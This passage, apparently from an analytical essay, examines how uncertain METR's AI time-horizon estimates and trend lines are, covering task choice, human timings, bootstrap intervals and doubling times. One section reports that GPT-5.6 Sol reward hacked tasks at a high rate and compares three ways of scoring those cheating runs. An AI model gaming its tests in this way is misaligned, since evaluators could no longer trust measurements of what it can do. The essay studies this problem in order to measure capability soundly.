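Changing which longer tasks counted had a much bigger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model may have seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over seven hours.

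Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. All five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1 are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 passed three of these every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon, rather than any unfair advantage.

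Human times are another source of error. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. A strong model's horizon depends on those tasks, so it is probably too high as well.

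METR tried to correct for this with a technique called SIMEX. METR added artificial noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated backward to estimate what they would be without noise. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR considered anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible. In a cruder test, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that wildly overestimated task lengths weren't responsible for the high estimates, although the horizons above eight hours were also longer than any task length in the capped data.

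The following table collects the figures for Opus 4.6. The one for a shared slope is calculated from METR's percentages.

| How the estimate is made | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | About 14.5 hours |
| Corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
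| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR concludes that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. That seems right, but nearly all the alternatives lie below 12 hours, so METR's note gives more reason to think the published figure is too high than too low, even though the interval extends much further above that figure than below it.

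### Three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol

So far, the uncertainty has come from choosing tasks and fitting a curve to the results, with the passes and failures themselves taken as given. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also made it hard to decide what counted as a pass. METR (2026) found that the model cheated, or reward hacked, at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

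METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same set of runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full-time working weeks. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, but under either of the other rules it appears far ahead of both.

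Very few runs can produce a spread like this. In the example with five 16-hour tasks, suppose the agent honestly passes two, fails one and cheats on two. If the cheating runs count as failures, it has passed two of five and its horizon is 10 hours. If they are discarded, it has passed two of three and its horizon is 36 hours. If they count as successes, it has passed four of five and its horizon is 79 hours. If it had also cheated on the task it failed, discarding the cheating runs or counting them as successes would give no upper limit.

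The usual rule of counting cheating as failure has the simplest justification. The horizon is supposed to indicate whether an agent can do a piece of work, and an agent that cheats hasn't done it. The rule also gives developers no reason to build models that look for loopholes. But a model that cheats at a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and in that case the estimate is too low. This matters most when a test is meant to find out whether a model could be dangerous, because an underestimate could be falsely reassuring.

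Discarding the cheating runs avoids that assumption. It treats them like runs interrupted by a power cut, which provide no evidence about what the agent could have done. This would be fair if cheating had nothing to do with difficulty, but a model may well be more likely to cheat when it is struggling. In that case, discarding the runs removes would-be failures and makes the model look better than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that should have constrained the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

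Counting the runs as successes is the hardest rule to defend as a way to measure a time horizon. An agent that takes a shortcut around a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work, because the shortcut may be far easier than the task. The rule also removes many of the remaining failures, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% until task length is at least nine times that of METR's longest task. The argument for the rule is that the scoring program accepted the submission and that finding a way around a test can take real skill, which is relevant to anyone worried about what an agent might achieve by ignoring its instructions.

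Without cheating, the model would have either passed or failed each of those runs, so the first and third rules give roughly the lowest and highest estimates it could have received. That range, from 11 to more than 270 hours, is too wide to be of much use, and rerunning the tests might not produce a reliable estimate either. METR believes that a model's rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

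METR's usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, seems the best of the three for a published series because it was in place before this model arrived and measures completed work. But METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but both kinds of evidence have limits. OpenAI built the model and supplied the scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve the report, although METR says their review didn't alter its conclusions. The trend can make a sudden leap seem unlikely, but it can't rule one out for a particular model. METR had measured the horizon partly to check for such a leap,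 but had to use the trend to judge which of its measurements to believe.

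## How much can a few long tasks and a few human timings tell us?

A few long tasks and a few human timings can place a strong model's time horizon within a broad range, but not within a factor of two. The time horizon depends on which tasks an agent attempts and which people METR times on them, and both samples are smaller than they look. TH1.1 yields well over a thousand results per agent, but many are repeat runs of the same tasks. METR had collected more than 800 human attempts for TH1.0 alone, but when METR (2026) released TH1.1, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The other 26 had estimates.

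### Why running a task again adds little

Suppose an agent attempts five long tasks eight times each. That makes 40 results, but an agent that can do a task will usually do it again, and an agent that lacks a skill the task needs will usually fail again. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They deal with it by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

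**n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

Here k is the number of tasks, m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between two runs of the same task. The effective sample size is km if r is 0. It falls to k if r is 1, because every run of a task then has the same outcome.

If r is 0.8, for example, an agent that passes half its runs overall has a 90% chance of passing a task it has already passed once. The five tasks with eight runs each then have an effective sample size of 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.8), or about 6. The table shows other combinations with the same correlation.

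| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40.0 |

The effective sample size can't exceed k/r, which is 6.25, however many times the agent repeats the five tasks. Adding five new tasks would double that limit.

This makes a large difference to the horizon. If the agent passes half its runs, 40 independent results would give its success rate a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but six give about 20. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, an 8-point error changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.4, and a 20-point error by a factor of about 2.7.

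Nguyen and Fithian checked how often an agent's repeated runs of a task in METR's data all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent and the fitted curves gave the right chances of success, this would happen for about 60% of agent-task pairs. The expected share is that high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The actual share was 83%.

In METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results, all runs had the same outcome on about two-thirds of the tasks near the model's horizon. GPT-5 passed half of those tasks every time and failed the other half every time. If each run independently had a 50% chance of success, eight runs would all match less than 1% of the time.

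That breakdown also allows a rough check on the value of 0.8. The correlation equals the variance of the success rates across tasks, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of the tasks with mixed results, the variance would be 1/6 and the correlation would be about 0.67. Forty runs on five such tasks would then give about as much information as seven independent results, instead of six.

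Runs of the same task agree, even though each starts afresh, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success across all of TH1.0, but that figure depends partly on the very short SWAA tasks. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* reported that it was only 51% without them.

A METR researcher replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always reduces how much of the variation human time explains. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of it, even if longer tasks were generally much harder. METR had added the SWAA tasks partly to test the relationship over a wider range, which is a good reason to include them. Still, about half the variation among the longer tasks comes from something other than human time, so when there are only a few of them, the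 results depend heavily on which ones happen to be in the suite.

### How METR's confidence intervals deal with repeated runs

METR's standard curve fit treats all the runs as independent. Nguyen and Fithian say this assumption is certainly wrong, but the curve could still be right. If every task has the same number of runs, eight passes on one task and eight failures on another balance out just as one pass and one failure would. It would be a mistake, though, to calculate the confidence interval as if every run were new evidence.

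Suppose an agent always passes three of five tasks and always fails the other two, so that it passes 24 of its 40 runs. If a computer drew 40 times at random from these runs, with repeats allowed, it would get 40 passes only about once in 750 million attempts. The results would vary little, so the confidence interval would be much too narrow. METR's bootstrap avoids this by drawing task families first, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks.

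If the computer draws five tasks first, it gets only passes about 8% of the time, because all five draws only have to come from the three successful tasks. Drawing runs within those tasks then changes nothing, since every run of a given task has the same result. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the agent had attempted each task once. When an agent's results on a task are mixed, drawing runs adds the uncertainty from that inconsistency.

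The bootstrap draws task families first, and each of METR's families contains between one and 20 tasks. If an agent succeeds at a whole family of similar puzzles, the bootstrap therefore includes or omits those successes largely as a group.

The curve fit uses a simpler rule, which weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as three independent tasks, and a family of four counts as two. By the formula for effective sample size, with one run per task, these counts are right only if the correlation between tasks is 0.25 in the family of nine and 1/3 in the family of four. Real families may have other correlations. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate how much the tasks in a family have in common, and their model also gives less weight to repeated runs. In practice, the weighting makes little difference to METR's horizons.

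More importantly, the bootstrap can draw only from tasks METR already has. If most tasks of a given length come from one field, nearly all the random draws will have the same imbalance.

### Did a few cybersecurity tasks decide the result?

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only six of the tasks in TH1.0 took people between two and four hours, and that most of those were cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of the six. It passed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

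A rough calculation shows how much six tasks can matter. TH1.0 had 14 tasks of one to four hours, eight of them under two hours and six over. Suppose the eight took 85 minutes each, the other six took 170, and the slope is again 0.6. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on the shorter tasks and never on the longer ones, these 14 tasks alone give a horizon of about 53 minutes. If it instead passes half of the longer ones, the horizon is about two and a half hours. METR's fit also uses many other tasks, which would make the difference smaller.

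The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because the same skills can help attackers. There is no direct evidence for this, but if so, the 59-minute figure partly reflected one company's caution about one field. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so another company could train on similar contests and raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at other work. The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its place on METR's chart. But developers already had commercial reasons to train models in cybersecurity and machine learning, and that training could have the same effect.

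Small differences in success rate can produce large differences in horizon. According to a comment on the essay, Opus 4.5 scored about 75% across the suite and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. If all 170 tasks had equal weight, those five percentage points would be eight or nine tasks.

METR staff disputed parts of the essay, especially its claim that choosing a logistic curve produces the exponential trend. But a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. After this exchange, he wrote METR's January 2026 note on the metric's limitations.

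The main objection therefore stands for TH1.0, although the suggestion that training on one field could manipulate the result is unproven. TH1.1 reduced the problem by adding more tasks but didn't remove it. Five machine learning problems accounted for most of the drop in Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks, so a few related tasks again had a large effect on the leading model's score.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin raises the related concern that models may have seen the answers. About 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST families in METR's original study to the published descriptions. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks METR used carry some risk of this.

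But Witkin counted families, and some families have many more tasks than others, so the share of tasks could be quite different. METR tested the effect on horizons more directly by removing the public tasks, and most models' horizons changed little. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth. The test doesn't fully settle the matter, because METR may have kept some of the tasks that worry Witkin.

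### Where the human times come from

Even if the set of tasks were perfectly balanced, the measurement would still depend on a second sample, the people who were timed. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task in TH1.1 typically had about four human attempts, and that only the successful ones count toward its human time.

People often fail at tasks that aren't very short. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. At a 51% success rate, four attempts at a longer task would produce about two usable times on average, although easy tasks probably have more and difficult tasks fewer.

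Two human timings give only a rough estimate of a task's length. If the errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of n timings divides the error by √n on a logarithmic scale, so METR's error factor of about three for a single timing shrinks to about 2.2 with two timings and 1.7 with four. A task recorded at eight hours from two timings could therefore easily be a four-hour or a 16-hour task.

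The share of tasks that rely on an expert's estimate instead of a human timing rose from about 12% in TH1.0 to 29% in TH1.1. Among tasks of eight hours or more, it was 84%. METR considers these estimates less precise than a single timing. When METR released TH1.1, it also revised the human times of 26 tasks it had used before.

Cost helps explain why long tasks have so few measured times. METR paid its baseliners $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, according to Witkin. At those rates, paying four people to spend 16 hours each on a task costs $3,200 to $6,400, and perhaps half of them will fail. Long tasks are therefore the hardest to time well, and they matter most for measuring strong models.

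Errors in task lengths affect a horizon more when they are all in the same direction. If METR overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, many of the errors cancel out, although they cancel less when only a few tasks lie near the horizon. If METR records every task as twice its true length, the horizon doubles too, because the curve depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the length of the task.

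### How errors in the human times change a horizon

METR calculates its published intervals as if the human times were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. This blog post deserves more caution than a reviewed paper because its author is pseudonymous and says that AI wrote practically all the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

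The confidence intervals became 14% wider. This modest increase doesn't mean the timings are accurate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a smaller error adds little to a larger one. To increase the total by 14%, the timing error must be about 55% as large as the error already in the interval. Widening Opus 4.6's interval of 5–66 hours by 14% on each side, on a logarithmic scale, would make it roughly 4–84 hours.

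An error shared by all the timings could change the estimates much more. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the recorded times were all too long or too short by the typical spread between people, horizons would shrink or grow by a factor of 2.3. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would become about five hours or about 28. This scenario has no stated probability, so that range is not another confidence interval.

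Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third works for six hours without finishing. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.4 hours. The third person would have needed more than six hours, if they could have finished at all. Even counting that attempt as six hours raises the mean to 3.3 hours, about 35% longer, so an agent that passes the task gets credit for a longer one.

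But failed attempts are hard to interpret. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that compares agents' success rates with those of METR's baseliners, explains that METR gives little weight to the human success rates because people had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Someone who stops after two hours may have found the task too hard or may have preferred to do something else. The attempt shows that two hours wasn't enough for that person, but not how much longer they would have needed, so any method that counts failures has to make an assumption about the extra time.

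Still, the correction seems to be in the right direction, though most of METR's own checks on Opus 4.6 moved the estimate the other way. A 28–47% increase would raise that model's estimate from 12 hours to between 15 and 18, whereas METR's correction for noisy timings lowered it. The two corrections address different errors, and it isn't clear what the estimate would be after both.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, because that requires data on which person attempted which task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for this data. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times would be too short for the harder tasks in particular, and the horizons of the strongest models would be too low. In this reanalysis, doubling times changed much less than individual horizons.

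### Were the baseliners the right people, with the right incentives?

Witkin thinks the human times are a worse problem than the unrealistic tasks. The people timed for HCAST came mainly through the professional contacts of METR's employees, and typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. These 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. METR's original study used 286 successful attempts for the longer tasks. Witkin calculates that this is about three per task, many of them by the same people. He doesn't think anyone can generalize from this sample to software engineers as a whole.

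He also objects that METR paid people by the hour in a study of how quickly they could work. METR also offered two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to succeed also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

Suppose someone earns $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. They earn $600 if they finish in four hours without being the fastest, $800 if they stretch the work to six hours, and $900 if they finish in three hours and beat everyone else. The bonuses therefore reward speed for anyone with a good chance of being the fastest, but someone who doesn't expect to be the fastest can earn more by working slowly. By doing so, they might miss the chance to start another paid task, if one is available.

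The two complaints imply opposite biases in the horizons. People with unusually strong qualifications probably finish faster than average engineers, which shortens the recorded times and lowers the horizons. Slow work for hourly pay raises the horizons by lengthening those times. Witkin is right that the setup leaves room for bias, but we can't conclude from these facts alone that METR's horizons are too high.

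Kwa and colleagues accept that a time horizon is always relative to the baseliners. METR wants the times of skilled newcomers, so it doesn't need a representative sample of all engineers. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that people from METR's own network are typical of skilled newcomers.

Timing only three people per task is a bigger problem for individual tasks than for the suite as a whole. If one person's speed is typically off by a factor of 2.3, the average of 140 randomly chosen people would be off by only about 7%, so chance alone is very unlikely to shift the whole scale by a factor of 2.3. A shared bias from recruitment or pay could do so, and timing more people from the same network under the same terms wouldn't remove it.

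Averaging reduces timing errors much less for the long tasks. If the five long tasks with measured times had two successes each, from ten different people, their average would typically be off by about 30%. The times for the other 26 are expert estimates, and experts may share a tendency to guess too high or too low.

METR has also compared its results with time horizons calculated from other benchmarks, and defenders of the metric cite the similar trends as support. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replied that people had guessed many of the task times in those benchmarks, so the comparisons could share the same errors. He added that developers train their models heavily for all these tests. This is a reasonable objection to treating the other benchmarks as independent confirmation. The concern about guessed times also applies to METR's own longest tasks, since most of their times are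 estimates.

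## How uncertain is the trend line?

METR's trend line is more reliable than most of the individual time horizons on it when it covers several years of models. METR has consistently found that horizons have doubled every six to seven months since 2019, and faster since 2023. Over shorter periods, the doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts and on the newest models, which METR can barely measure. METR's data therefore don't show whether progress sped up in 2026.

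### How one model can tilt the line

METR calculates a doubling time in two stages, as Jonas Moss (2026) explains in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It first estimates each model's horizon from that model's passes and fails. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, using only models that set a new record. The method is ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is:

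**slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²**

Here xᵢ is a model's release date in months, x̄ is the average release date, and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon. The slope is then the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

Suppose five models come out three months apart, with horizons of 1.5, 2.5, 4.2, 7.1 and 12 hours. These horizons double every four months, so the trend line's slope is 0.25 doublings per month. Relative to the average release date, the models come out at -6, -3, 0, 3 and 6 months, and the squares of these numbers add up to 90. Each extra doubling in the last model's horizon therefore adds 6/90, or 1/15, to the slope.

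METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Moving the last model in the example from 12 to 66 hours adds 2.46 doublings, which raises the slope to 0.41 and shortens the doubling time to 2.4 months. Moving it to 5 hours lowers the slope to 0.17 and lengthens the doubling time to 6.0 months. The table also shows the effect of fitting the line to 13 models over three years instead of five over one year.

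| Last model's horizon | Doubling time, 5 models in one year | Growth per year, 5 models | Doubling time, 13 models in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6.0 months | 4-fold | 4.2 months |
| 12 hours | 4.0 months | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
| 66 hours | 2.4 months | 31-fold | 3.6 months |

A longer line is much steadier, but it also takes longer to register a real change of pace.

The oldest model in the example has as much influence as the newest, but METR can measure older models more precisely because they fail many of its tasks. The interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes in TH1.1, a factor of about four. For Opus 4.6, the factor is 13. Ordinary least squares ignores this difference. If the fit instead weighted each point by its precision, with the first four as precise as GPT-4's and the last as imprecise as Opus 4.6's, the last point would count about a third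 as much as each of the others. The doubling time would then range from 3.0 to 4.9 months instead of 2.4 to 6.0.

The example simplifies by moving only one model. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a different set of tasks would often move several of them in the same direction. If all of them moved equally, the slope wouldn't change, but if only the recent ones moved, the slope could change more than in the example.

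Using only record-setting models also biases the trend line. A model whose strengths happen to match METR's tasks is more likely to set a record, so luck raises the line somewhat. This would hardly affect the slope if luck raised all the estimates equally, but it can raise the newest ones more.

### The doubling time depends on the start date and the tasks

When METR released TH1.1, it published doubling times for three starting dates with both task suites. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gave them.

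| Models included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun the pre-2023 models on the new suite, so the TH1.1 figure since 2019 uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two matching figures of 196 days are therefore only partly independent.

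The TH1.1 doubling times imply very different yearly growth. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, about sevenfold if they double every 131 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

Much of the difference between starting the trend line in 2023 and starting it in 2024 comes from one flat stretch. In TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version has 3.6, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has 320. The horizon doubled about every 4.9 months measured from the first GPT-4, but about every 3.7 months measured from the second, because the later start leaves out eight months with almost no growth. The flat stretch may itself be partly noise, since the same two versions had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes in TH1.0.

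In March 2025, the original paper suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, based on only about six models. Later models, which weren't in the paper's data, kept to a fast pace. This makes the case for a faster pace since 2024 stronger than if someone had picked the starting date after seeing all the data, since doing that can usually turn up a stretch that looks fast.

It was less clear at the time how much faster the trend had become. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Both of his recent figures are longer than the 109 days that METR found five months later for the whole period since 2024, on the same suite. METR had more models by then, and the two calculations may have differed in other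 ways, but a gap this large shows that estimates over one or two years are unsettled.

Changing the task suite also made the recent trend look faster. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, even though about two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite (TH1.1) came from the old one (TH1.0). METR also changed its testing software and used a somewhat different set of models, but it attributes the shift mainly to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models.

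GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how this steepens the trend line. In TH1.0, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released 21 months later. That is about four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. In TH1.1, the same two models have horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is nearly six doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

METR's new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR explains that this isn't very reassuring, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. If so, neither the old estimate nor the new one is simply wrong, and the pace of progress depends somewhat on which tasks people want agents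 to do.

Redefining the horizon can greatly change the trend line's slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest tasks that a model completes at least as reliably as METR's human baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference arises because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. The new horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve. If the two curves fall at similar rates, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. For example, with a slope of 0.6 for the model and 0.43 for people, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing by 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.43), or about 3.5 doublings. This definition compares agents with people directly, but it relies on the baseliners' failure rates,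 which METR distrusts.

### Equal steps on the chart may not be equal improvements

A doubling time treats every doubling alike, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian found that this doesn't hold between two and 30 minutes, where tasks get longer for people but hardly any more difficult for AI agents. Their basic model replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

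**logit p(t) = α − β f(log₂ t)**

Here α is the agent's ability, β controls how quickly success falls as difficulty rises, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline for f, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and require only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 AI models in the analysis share the same f, so data from all of them help determine its shape. A fuller version of the statistical model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family to resemble each other.

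To find an agent's horizon, the statisticians use f in reverse to convert ability into human time. Where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a large increase in the horizon. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only a quarter of a unit in the flat region. The same gain in ability that raises one agent's horizon from one hour to two hours would then raise the horizon of an agent in the flat region from two minutes to about half an hour.

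The spline gives noticeably different horizons for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. The flat region therefore affects estimates for GPT-4-era models more than estimates for the latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities without converting them back into human time. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the picture was almost the same. The abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996) and match METR's chart better than the spline's horizons do.

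This probably happens because METR's straight line cuts through the flat region instead of following it. METR's estimates depend on an agent's results across the whole suite, so they measure ability well even where the conversion to minutes is inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have been measuring ability all along, and that if f isn't straight, the results shouldn't be called time horizons.

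The chart's rise doesn't depend on every time label being right, which supports its use as a record of progress. But the statisticians chose how far to stretch the ability scale by fitting it to METR's horizons, so the rescaled abilities would have had much the same slope as METR's chart whatever that slope was. They can therefore confirm the shape of the trend, but not how many months a doubling takes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their models don't use release dates, so the pattern over time comes from the data rather than from an assumption.

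### Why many timing errors cancel out

Errors in the human times have little effect on the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis under several assumptions about those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although individual horizons changed by much more.

An error shared by all the models doesn't affect the slope of the trend line. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every point on the logarithmic scale should be higher by log₂ 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, which raises the line without making it steeper. With a four-month doubling time, the error changes the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

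Errors that are nearly the same for all models also have little effect on the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, growth over the whole period would rise by only 0.2 doublings. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the doubling time would shorten by roughly 3%.

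An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out of the trend, because it affects stronger models more, as they have longer horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the harder tasks had stronger baseliners, but that bias would be an error of this kind.

Suppose that in the five-model example the recorded times are right for 1.5-hour tasks but increasingly too short for longer ones, until a task recorded at 12 hours would have taken the usual baseliner 24. The last model's 12-hour horizon should then be 24 hours. Horizons would have grown 16-fold in a year instead of eightfold, with a doubling time of three months instead of four.

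The trend line could also overstate the pace of improvement. METR suspects that many of the longest recorded times are too high, which would make the newest horizons too long.

Kwa and colleagues ran into this kind of error when they calculated horizons from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The trend was again exponential, but the doubling time was shorter than on METR's own tasks. They thought the time estimates for the easier problems were too low, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the line too steep.

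ErnestScribbler's result therefore suggests that the trend holds despite many errors in timing people, but it doesn't cover the choice of tasks or the starting date. Changing the task suite alone shifted the doubling time since 2024 by about twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

### Did the pace change in 2026?

The high estimates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview made many people think that progress had sped up. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

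The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, half that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out about two months after GPT-5.2, and Mythos Preview about four months after. The table shows the expected horizons for the two newer models under each of METR's TH1.1 doubling times, starting from GPT-5.2's horizon.

| Doubling time | Expected for Opus 4.6 | Expected for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
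| 196 days | 7.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 131 days | 8.3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 89 days | 9.7 hours | 15.6 hours |
| METR's estimate (95% interval) | 12 hours (5–66) | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

Both estimates are higher than even the fastest trend predicts, which is some evidence for a fast pace. But every prediction in the table lies within METR's interval for that model. The horizon of GPT-5.2 is also uncertain. The two newer models attempted the same few long tasks, so one error could have raised both estimates. The results are compatible with a speedup, a continuation of the pace since 2024, and even the slower average since 2019.

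A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could support the view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He rejects that view because of results from unreleased models, which don't come from METR's time-horizon chart.

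If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and horizons still double every four months, a model released three months later should have a horizon 1.7 times as long as Mythos Preview's. If horizons now double every two months, it should be 2.8 times as long. With intervals as wide as those in the table, measuring one more model wouldn't be enough to tell which is true.

Moss's analysis shows that the longer record also leaves the trend uncertain. He fitted four differently shaped curves to METR's TH1.1 data, and they fitted about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts.

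Even a modest acceleration can have this effect. In the five-model example, the horizon grew from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year. That growth could follow a curve that doubles every four months, or one whose doubling time shortens smoothly from five months to 3.3 over the year. The two curves never differ by more than about 10%, far less than the error in a single horizon estimate. If both continue in the same way for another year, the steady curve reaches 96 hours and the accelerating one about 220.

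Evidence from other measures is mixed. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. But METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Ramez Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data cover only four months and a different kind of task, so they can't show that METR's own trend slowed.

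## Is a 50% success rate too low a bar?

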